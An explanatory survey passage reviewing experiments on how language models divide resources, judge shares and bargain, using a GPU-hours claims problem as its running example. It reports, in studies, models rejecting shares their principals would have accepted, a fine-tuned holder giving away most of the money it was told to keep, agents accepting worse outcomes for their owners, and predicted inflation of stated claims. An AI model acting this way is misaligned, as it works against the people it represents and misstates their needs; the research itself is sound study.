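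An envy-free allocation of separate items may not exist. Cookson and colleagues therefore used a weaker criterion, *envy-freeness up to one item*, which allows envy if removing one item from the other person's bundle would end it. Some allocation always meets this criterion. The researchers scored how close each answer came to meeting it. A score of 35% means the most envious person valued their own bundle at only 35% of someone else's after that removal. They compared the models with a standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values.

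| | Total value, as % of the maximum | Envy-freeness up to one item, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 86 | 100 |

The models gave up most of the protection against envy for 6 to 8 points of total value. The gap widened when some people valued every item more highly, because the total is then largest if those people get nearly everything, and the models mostly favored a larger total. When there were exactly as many items as people, however, they tended to give everyone one item, even if this was inefficient. They also did better at avoiding envy in the Spliddit problems, where each person's values add up to 1,000.

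Calling the items heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference, at least with a one-line description. Listing the values item by item rather than person by person raised the total under Claude and Gemini, probably because this made it easier to see who valued each item most. Cookson and colleagues point out that this effect makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that misses the highest total may be trading it for fairness or may have failed to find it.

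Cookson and colleagues also tested two ways of asking for the weaker envy criterion. One prompt presented it as a definition of fairness, and the allocations improved but still got worse as people's values diverged. The other posed the same condition as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods. With that prompt, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady however much the values differed, but Claude still tried to maximize the total value. They conclude that stating a mathematical objective works best, because the word "fair" brings in whatever else a model associates with it.

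Someone who wants a model to divide GPU-hours in proportion to claims would probably do better to write out the formula than to ask for a fair division. But once the formula is written out, ordinary software could do the division without a model. Cookson and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a model identifies the problem from people's descriptions and an algorithm decides the allocation. In a claims problem, the model might judge which figures are debts, which are needs and which are only requests.

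### From items to hours

These results don't carry over directly to claims on one resource. A divider can raise the total value of different items by matching them to the parties' tastes, but GPU-hours are all alike. If each GPU-hour does as much good for A as for B, admissible splits don't differ in total value or Pareto optimality.

Envy-freeness does single out a split. B never envies A, because A can have at most 40 hours and B always has at least 60. A could use 40 of B's hours, so A envies B unless it has its own full 40. Only the split of 40 and 60 is free of envy, and this is the CEA award. The same holds for more claimants, since anyone whose claim goes partly unmet must have at least as much as everyone else. (The algorithm that Cookson and colleagues used agrees, because it maximises the same product as the Nash bargaining solution with a fallback of zero.)

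Equitability also favours CEA if measured in hours, but it favours the proportional split if measured by the fraction of need met. If the 2024 models behaved the same way with GPU-hours, the low-envy ones might choose CEA, while a divider seeking equal satisfaction might choose the proportional rule. This is only a deduction from the definitions, and a model could easily treat a familiar-looking debt problem differently.

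The GPU problem requires choosing only one number between 0 and 40, whereas five people can divide 15 items in about 30 billion ways. A model's split of the hours should therefore reveal more about its norm and less about its ability to search. Claims may also reflect what somebody owes a person, whereas values measure how much the person would enjoy something. None of the models in these experiments had to consider whether anyone was entitled to an item. Cookson and colleagues leave divisible goods as an open question.

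### Judging whether a share is acceptable

A model can also judge a division that somebody else has made. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reused an earlier experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates with ten items of treasure. For each person, they asked each model the same ten questions in the same order, a total of 1,500 per model. The model judges its own share, so it is not an impartial divider, but the experiment includes much newer models, among them GPT-5.6-Terra.

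The models gave the same answer as the matched person 55% to 67% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would match about 50% of the time. Perfect agreement was impossible because people who saw the same question often disagreed. Larger and more capable models did no better. Phi-4, a small open model, had the highest score, while GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with people 61% of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large.

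Han and colleagues varied which guarantees the share met. One guarantee, called *proportionality* in the fair-division literature, is that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. It has little to do with the proportional rule and is closer to securement. People accepted about half of the shares that met only weaker guarantees. Most models accepted far fewer, and the most advanced ones accepted almost none, although they nearly always accepted an envy-free allocation. The leaning towards envy-freeness in the 2024 experiments therefore persists, at least when a model judges its own share.

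The results also depended on how the question was asked. Participants saw either only their own items or everybody's. In some versions they judged whether their share was acceptable, and in others they chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. The table gives the percentage of shares that participants accepted or kept.

| | Own items shown | All items shown | "Acceptable?" | "Keep or swap?" |
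|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models. When the models were shown only their own items, 75% to 100% of their answers were based on whether they had a quarter of the total. When they were asked about swapping and the allocation was not envy-free, 65% to 97% were based only on their own gain. Replacing the pirates in the scenario with siblings or refugees had no such consistent effect. A model may apply a different criterion depending on what it has to decide, even when the division is the same.

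Han and colleagues state that the experiment leaves out need and merit, so it can't show whether a model in A's position would accept 25 hours because B needs more. It does suggest that models may reject divisions that the people they act for would have accepted, and Han and colleagues warn that this could block useful agreements.

### Handing out work over many rounds

A divider of computing time would usually make many decisions in a row and see the results. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, simulated something like this with 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model assigned 63 sets of 50 questions, one question at a time, to 12 smaller models of differing ability, and could reassign questions that a recipient got wrong. Shi and colleagues treated each assignment as a benefit to its recipient, like paid work.

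They measured efficiency as correct answers relative to the amount of output used. They measured fairness as one minus the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks. The final score is fairness times efficiency, averaged over the 63 sets. They also scored simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
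|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest score of the 20) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score of the 20) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Always the recipient with fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put total output ahead of equality. All 20 models distributed the work less equally than random choice would. But if they were aiming for output, they did poorly, since none reached 60% of the efficiency of the simple rule that favours recipients with good results. Both deliberate rules in the table outscored every model, and random choice outscored 15 of them.

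Part of the explanation may be that the allocators started with a rating of each recipient's general ability. Several leading chat models followed these ratings more closely than they followed the recipients' actual results. The allocators also saw only the last three rounds, which probably made it harder to learn who was doing well. Some of the inequality could therefore come from trust in the ratings rather than from any view about efficiency.

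When Shi and colleagues limited the models' reasoning, the work became more concentrated. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could write only one sentence before choosing. Promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models. The largest increase was 0.23, for Claude Sonnet 4 under threat. Appeals to social standards raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.02.

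These results may not show a weakness. The persuasion was in the system prompt, where an operator normally sets a model's goals, and a divider told that its operator will penalise inequality should probably take that into account. The results would be more worrying if a recipient had made the threats, as B might when pleading for more hours.

The fairness measure also does not depend on need. Applied to the GPU-hours, it would give 1 to the fifty-fifty split, 0.90 to CEA and 0.75 to the proportional split, whatever the agents needed. The recipients in the simulation had no claims to the tasks they received and no use for them.

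### Patients who need the same thing

In medical experiments the patients have a real need, but it is usually the same for all of them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, which of two patients should get a single kidney. The patients differed in attributes such as age, drinking and number of dependants. The models agreed with the majority of people when every attribute favoured the same patient, but often disagreed when the attributes favoured different patients.

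People and models differed mainly in how they combined considerations. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In the contested cases, models gave more weight than people to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. As far as these attributes bear on need at all, the models put more weight than people did on how much a patient would benefit.

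The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the average case, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. People often flipped a coin when they had the option, but models rarely did. Training small models on 3,960 human choices raised one model's accuracy in predicting further human choices from 58% to 77%. The trained models also started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

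Newer models did the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Two patients need the same kidney, and the only difference between them is that one has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 3.2% gave it to the other, and the rest left it to chance. Most models left it to chance nearly every time. Configurations with reasoning chose the patient without the habit in 9.4% of cases, and configurations without reasoning did so in 24.7%.

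The models rated the other patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost exactly the human average of 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. In their written reasoning, they mostly acknowledged the responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. The models with reasoning switched on were, if anything, more likely to choose at random.

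Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option did not explain the difference from the earlier experiments. They attribute the difference to the patients, who here were identical except for one fact that the models did not use. Lung cancer and hip replacement cases gave much the same result. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose the random option.

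This is useful evidence about claims problems in which every claimant needs the same minimum amount and there is only enough for some of them. If three agents each need 40 hours to finish a job and have 100 hours to share, recent models might well draw lots to decide which two jobs get finished. They might also decline to penalise an agent whose owner never fixed wasteful code. But the models may be less willing to judge patients than to judge companies. Fixing the code would also change how many hours the job needs, whereas the patients in these stories needed one kidney whatever they had done.

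### Households with different needs

Allocating homelessness services is closer to a problem of unequal needs. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive service. The other would get emergency shelter. The models saw household details, a forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, or both. The researchers repeated each pair ten times in each of these three versions.

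Given only household details, the models favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, as lay people had in an earlier experiment. Given only the forecasts, they became very consistent, and seven of the eight usually gave the better service to the lower-risk household. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently favoured the higher-risk household. In the earlier experiment, some people favoured the lower-risk household and others the higher-risk one. Choosing the lower-risk household looks like a preference for good outcomes, although a household that is likely to do well anyway may not gain the most from extra help.

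Pokharel and colleagues also had models rank real households in St. Louis by vulnerability, based on the households' answers to intake questionnaires. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep it private, the researchers used two small models that could run on their own machines, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The researchers ran this procedure twice.

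Even the two rankings from the same model agreed poorly, with a rank correlation that ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation with the two official scoring systems was between −0.20 and 0.22. So these models' rankings did not reflect the local authorities' definitions of need, or any stable definition of the models' own.

The official scores are not a very good standard either. Critics say the main questionnaire is biased and oversimplifies needs. For families and young people, it barely predicted who received intensive services. A model could in principle differ from such scores because it judges need better, but that is hard to argue for these models because their own answers were inconsistent.

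In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of inconsistency. A model may give different rankings on different runs. It may also contradict itself within one run by putting household 1 ahead of household 2, 2 ahead of 3, and 3 ahead of 1. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same households and on emergency-room patients. Llama 3 had the fewest circular judgements on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 had the most stable rankings from run to run but the most circular judgements on three of the four datasets.

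More comparisons made the rankings more stable but left the rate of circular judgements roughly constant. If a divider used such a model to rank GPU jobs by need, more comparisons would therefore make the ranking more stable without removing its contradictions. Larger models may well do better on both counts, but consistency alone would not be enough, since a model that always put the best-documented job first could be perfectly stable and free of circular judgements.

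## How language model agents split resources when they bargain

No published experiment on bargaining between language model agents appears to use a standard claims problem either. The closest one gives two sides unequal needs for road space. The others leave out unequal needs, hide them, or have agents argue about the needs of third parties, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents would split the 100 GPU-hours.

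### Unequal needs on a shared road

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two agents bargain over road space. One represented self-driving vehicles and the other human-driven ones, and both knew how dense each kind of traffic was. In every round, each agent claimed a share of the road. If the two claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got its claim and any remainder went unused. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%. After five rounds without agreement, the two sides got shares in proportion to their traffic.

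Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Zhou and colleagues told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to look for a division fair to both sides. The researchers ran 1,080 negotiations but analysed the splits only for 135 in which both agents had been told to get as much as possible. Of those 135, 43 ended in agreement.

The agreed splits followed need closely. The rank correlation between the self-driving vehicles' share of the traffic and their share of the road was 0.935. But the splits were more equal than proportional division. When self-driving vehicles were the smaller group, they got 4.6 percentage points more than their share of the traffic on average, and when they were the larger group, they got 9.1 points less. (The loss is probably bigger than the gain because the agreements left about 4% of the road unclaimed.)

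This looks like a preference for equality, but selfish bargaining could also produce it. Suppose the densities have a ratio of one to three, like the claims of A and B. The fallback gives the smaller group 25% of the road and the larger group 75%, but by the fifth round, delay has reduced the value of these shares to 16.4 and 49.2 points. Agreeing in the first round saves the 34.4 points lost to delay. The Nash bargaining solution divides that saving equally, so the groups get 33.6% and 66.4%. The smaller group therefore gets 8.6 points more than its proportional share, even though neither side cares about fairness.

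The agents agreed least often when the two groups were the same size, in only one of 15 negotiations, compared with 42 of the 120 with unequal densities. This suggests that they were not strongly drawn to equal splits, which would have made groups of the same size the easiest case. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment, by contrast, people without claims only ever agreed on equal splits. When both agents were instructed to be fair, they agreed 99% of the time, usually in the first round, but more than a quarter of their agreements left at least a fifth of the road unused.

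Knowing more about needs sometimes made agreement less likely. In half the negotiations, the agents also learned that human drivers need more space per vehicle because they react more slowly. When a fair-minded agent for the human drivers faced an aggressive opponent, this information reduced the agreement rate from 70% to 55%. The fair-minded agent cited the extra space needed for safety to justify a larger claim.

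The road isn't quite a claims problem, because the two densities never add up to more than 1, and the road could satisfy both if they were claims. The shortage comes only from what the agents ask for. Zhou and colleagues also compared the splits only with proportional division, which their fallback had already made a natural reference point for the agents.

### Private projects and a shared pool

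In the GPU example, A may not know what B needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game with the same uncertainty, in which two agents draw on a common stock of materials such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has a budget and three private projects that need different mixtures of materials. One project might need 3 units of wood and 2 of stone and earn 50 points. In each of the game's four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply of any material, neither agent earns anything in that round.

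Some scenarios put the agents in more conflict than others. Yao and colleagues measured this by dividing the highest possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the pool to itself. A ratio of 1 means both agents can achieve their best results at the same time, while 0.5 means they can earn no more together than one of them could earn alone.

The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. They used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when given all the information, so poor results came from the interaction. At a ratio of 0.5, agents that could exchange messages earned 63% of the highest joint reward on average, compared with 18% for agents that could not.

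The two agents ordered the same amount of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the highest joint reward. Yao and colleagues call this *perfunctory fairness*, an equal division that is safe and easy to accept but not based on what the projects require.

To find out how much of the trouble came from missing information, they ran another 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the projects from the start.

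| Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a needless equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that reached the maximum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor but valid allocations repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The agents made two thirds fewer needless equal splits, but they did not find the best allocation any more often, and they became twice as likely to stick with a mediocre one.

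Yao and colleagues gave both agents the same maximum reward in every scenario, so the game doesn't isolate a norm for unequal needs. The agents need different things, but neither needs more overall, unlike in the GPU example, where B does. An agent can therefore improve on an equal split by noticing that it needs stone and its partner needs wood, without deciding whether the needier side should get more.

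Equal splits that lower the total may also not always be perfunctory. When interests conflict, the highest joint reward may require one agent to earn much more than the other, and an agent that cared about equal rewards might knowingly accept a smaller total. But we would then expect agents to take turns earning more, since that would give them a high total and fairly equal rewards over four rounds. The higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and agents took turns through all four rounds only 2.2% of the time.

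### Three explanations of an equal split

Suppose agents A and B agree on 50 GPU-hours each, although A can use only 40 and B needs 120. They may be following a *fairness norm* that amounts should be equal. They may be taking a *shortcut*, because an equal split is easy to propose and a better one would take more messages to find. Or they may be *ignorant* of these needs.

Learning each other's needs should end an equal split if the agents chose it out of ignorance, but not if they hold a firm norm of equal amounts. The games with visible projects are therefore evidence against a firm norm, at least for Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The agreements about the road are also evidence against one, because needs were public and the shares followed them closely.

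It is harder to tell whether the agents split equally as a shortcut or because they didn't know each other's projects. Showing them each other's projects informs them, but it also saves them the work of asking. Yao and colleagues favour the shortcut explanation, since the agents could have asked and often settled for equal amounts instead. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used up its messages more often than the other two models, yet it also ordered equal amounts most often, in 15.9% of rounds against 12.7% for Qwen and 10.7% for GPT-5 mini. This doesn't fit the shortcut explanation well, because a model saving effort would presumably send fewer messages. Still, three models are too few to draw much from this, and long conversations can also be unproductive.

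The rise in repeated allocations suggests that the agents still took shortcuts when projects were visible. They no longer needed the equal split as an easy solution, because they could quickly find a workable plan and keep to it.

Agents might also follow a weaker norm of splitting equally until someone gives a reason not to. This norm predicts the same results as ignorance in all of these experiments, because the equal split disappears once someone gives a reason.

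If agents still split equally after needs are disclosed, that doesn't prove they hold a norm of equal division either. In the bargaining experiments of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately but made little use of them. Opening offers and small accommodating moves influenced the negotiation more. An agent might know that B needs 120 hours and still settle on 50 because the opening offer was 50.

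### Offers of more than half

The *ultimatum game* involves neither needs nor conversation. One player proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing, as in Niszczota and Antoniou's second experiment. People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and the most common offer is half. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in both roles, with sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars, in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*

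| Model | Average offer (%) | Average minimum it would accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Two of the small models gave away well over half, which is more than any ordinary norm of equality would justify. The averages also combine very different offers from the same model. Llama 3.3's average of 44% is similar to what people offer, but Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, at the smallest stake, it offered another AI about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Experiments in which a model has no principal may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would bargain for one.

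In their written explanations, the models mostly mentioned fairness as a way to avoid refusal. When they wrote that it was unclear what the other side needed or would accept, they tended to recommend a generous offer. Uncertainty about needs may therefore raise an offer above an equal split rather than move it towards one. Many of these offers were high even as a way to avoid refusal, since every model would itself have accepted less than it typically offered. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its number, so the word "fair" in a message is poor evidence of a fairness norm.

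A tendency to be agreeable could explain some of the generosity. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. But people made offers that fitted fairness norms and were refused more often, while GPT-4o agents conceded more and the other agents usually accepted their offers. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may concede less, as GPT-5 mini did in the ultimatum game.

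### When one side already holds the resource

In most of these games, the resource belongs to nobody at the start. But if B is first in the queue and takes all 100 hours, A has to ask B for some of them. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with money in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. A *holder* has 100 dollars and is told to prioritize keeping as much as possible, though it may donate if it judges that reasonable. A *requester* tries to raise money for a cause. Fifteen agents met each other in both roles, in 1,049 negotiations.

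The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variation in how much money was transferred, and the identity of the requester explained 2%. Five extreme agents accounted for part of this gap. Three were holders that gave away almost nothing, and the other two were models that the researchers had trained to persuade but that were unusually easy to persuade. Without these five agents, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation and the requester's explained 4%.

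Equal splits almost disappeared in this setting. Holders gave nothing in 47% of the negotiations and everything in 11%, and only 27 negotiations ended at exactly 50 dollars. Agents apparently favor equal shares much less when one side owns the money and has instructions to keep it than when they divide a common pool.

Requesters pleaded for one identifiable person in half the negotiations, raising 19.8% of the money, and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half, raising 22.0%. The difference is too small to matter. Need may still influence holders, since every requester pleaded some need and the researchers did not vary how much money the need called for.

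Training that had nothing to do with fairness drastically changed how much a holder gave away. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations in which the assistant always tries to persuade people and almost never declines a request. As a holder, the model gave away 84% of its money, up from 12%. If B's owner uses such a model to hold the GPU-hours, A may get its 40 hours just by asking, but an agent that doesn't need any hours may get them the same way.

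### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a more capable agent increases the joint gain or takes more of it. They ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models, ranked mainly by LMArena scores, a public rating of chatbots. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided jointly which projects to fund. More capable agents increased the joint gain and also extracted more from weaker opponents. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

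An agent can get more than its counterpart without exploiting it, so measuring exploitation requires a fair benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a thesis version of the work, used the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties. It used Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays according to how much it benefits, for joint projects. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in the games about items and treaties. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, treaty bargaining was more robust to capability gaps than the other two games, so the effect of game type seems less settled than the general trend.

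Capability also mattered in other experiments. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that more capable agents realised more of the available gains in supply-chain bargaining and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off. An agent can therefore earn more without taking anything from the other side. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that advanced models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. However, the models kept distinct strategies and did not converge on a single rational one.

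A rigid, tough strategy can also work. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, reports on nine model variants that divided items they valued differently. The strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and struck the best balance between total welfare and fairness.

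Inferring a norm from a split is risky when the negotiating models differ in capability. Suppose A and B settle on 30 and 70 hours. A guaranteed minimum of 20 hours followed by proportional division would give exactly this split, but B may just have had the better negotiator. Swapping the models while keeping the claims fixed would show whether the split depends on the claims or the models.

### Tone and reasons

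How an agent words an offer can affect whether the other side accepts it. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had one GPT-4 agent propose a division of ten tokens to another. The proposer asked for five, six or seven tokens for itself, politely or dismissively, and with or without a proper explanation. Half the tasks were collaborative and half competitive. Five runs of each combination produced 120 offers.

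The other agent mostly accepted equal splits in the collaborative setting, but it sometimes refused one because the proposer was rude. It accepted six to four mainly when the offer was both polite and well explained, and it almost never accepted seven to three. In a simple statistical model of the decisions, the size of the split mattered most. The second most important factor was respect in collaborative tasks and the quality of the explanation in competitive ones.

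Binkyte had instructed the responding agent to assess tone and explanation, so unsurprisingly both affected its decisions. The more useful result is that they could not make a very unequal split acceptable. But nothing in the task established that the proposer needed more. If B showed that its job takes three times as many hours as A's, a reasoned request for 75 hours might well be more successful than a request for seven tokens out of ten.

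### Agreeing on a principle

Agents can also discuss the principle before they know what it will give them. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer with groups of agents in place of students. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing incomes, without knowing which income its members would get. This imitates John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people choose fairly when they don't know their own position. The main comparison used 34 groups of people and 33 of agents. Deck and colleagues then tried models from China and models from the US, with 33 groups for each country.

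| Principle the group chose | People | Agents | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average income with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average income with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

People and agents both preferred the guaranteed minimum, but the agents did so more uniformly. However, the agents' preference varied with the model and the language. Nearly half the groups of Chinese models chose to maximise the lowest income instead. Out of 34 groups in each language, 30 chose the guaranteed minimum when the agents' role descriptions were in English, 27 when they were in Mandarin and 17 when they were in Spanish. Fifteen of the Spanish groups reached no agreement.

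Applied to GPU-hours, the favourite principle would guarantee A and B some minimum and then allocate the remaining hours wherever they do the most good. The guaranteed-minimum rule of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues is similar but divides the remainder differently. The favourite principle doesn't specify the minimum, and most of the dispute between A and B would be about how high it should be.

Agents may not bargain by the principles they endorse behind a veil of ignorance. The agents in Deck and colleagues' experiment did not know their own position, but an agent that bargains for A knows that A needs 40 hours and would benefit from a high minimum. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment, the people who bargained agreed on much more equal splits than the ones outsiders called fair.

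### Dividing hospital resources between patients

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents discussed over three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. The agents were given explicit unequal needs to consider, but these were the patients' needs rather than their own. A trauma patient might need a bed, a ventilator and nursing, while another patient needed surgery and medicine. One agent followed an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The other had no such guidance in half of the 600 debates, and in the other half was instructed to discriminate by age, race and similar attributes.

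Chaki and colleagues scored each patient by the fraction of required resources they received, counting any amount of a resource as received. The table gives the average score of the worst-served patient in debates between the guided agent and a discriminating one. Each debate has two scores because each agent submitted its own final allocation.

| Theory of the guided agent | Guided agent's allocation | Discriminating agent's allocation |
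|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (most expected survival) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian (best for the worst-off) | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics (extra weight for the vulnerable) | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The discriminating agent's proposal was much less harsh after it argued with a prioritarian than after it argued with a Rawlsian. Chaki and colleagues conclude that argument reduces bias but doesn't remove it, and that negotiation can produce fairer results than either agent would alone. The scores support the second conclusion less well because they describe two separate allocations rather than one the agents agreed on.

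The theory an agent received did not reliably predict its results. The agent meant to help the worst-off helped them less than the prioritarian agent did. When facing an agent without special instructions, the prioritarian agent also achieved higher expected survival than the utilitarian one, 5.54 versus 5.17. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, tend to help the disadvantaged whatever theory they receive. Or the models may not be very good at working out which allocation a theory recommends.

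The scoring also does not reflect how the agents divide the nursing hours, which is what the classical rules address. One hour counts as much as twenty, so a patient's score is the same whether the split is equal, proportional to need or something else.

### Bargaining for real people

Anthropic designed Project Deal, a marketplace for its employees, partly to find out whether stronger models would get better deals, and they did. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than 4,000 dollars, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. On average, sellers with Claude Opus 4.5 earned 2.68 dollars more per item than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid 2.45 dollars less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal, which was a little over 20 dollars. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice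 their disadvantage.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books on their behalf. The employees also ranked ten books to test how well the agents understood their tastes. The agents put pairs of books in the same order as the employees they represented 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

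Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents had too little information about the people they represented, rather than because the agents traded badly. Most laboratory games miss this problem because the experimenter gives each agent exact preferences. A's agent can't explain to B that A's job needs 40 hours if it doesn't have that information, however willing B is to listen. Anthropic also reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

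The agents instructed to be tough did slightly better for their owners, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could bring one home. This is the clearest case in these trials of agents accepting a worse result for their owners to make sure everybody got a minimum. They may have done so because the event was meant to send everyone home with a book they would enjoy, rather than because of a norm of their own.

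## What happens when agents state their own claims

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter guaranteed the needs or gave them to the agents as facts. Outside the laboratory, the 120-hour figure would usually come from B, which gains from it, and only B's owner may know whether the job could run in 70 hours. Theory predicts that agents will overstate their claims unless doing so would leave them worse off. Experiments with language models partly confirm this, though the agents in some of them had instructions to maximise their own results.

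### Why unchecked claims grow

Suppose the cluster caps each claim at its 100 available hours, so B's claim of 120 counts as 100. The table shows how A's award then depends on the claim A states.

| A states | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 28.6 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 50 |
| CEA | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CEL | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Talmud | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

(With two claimants and this cap, CEL and the Talmud rule always agree.)

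If both agents state 100, every rule that treats equals equally gives them 50 hours each. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus proved a general version of this in 2012, which Zumer and colleagues summarise. Suppose every claimant may state any figure up to the same limit, and the rule treats equals equally, preserves order and hands out the whole estate. In any equilibrium, where no claimant can gain by changing only their own claim, each gets an equal share of the estate, or the limit if that is smaller, whichever such rule is used.

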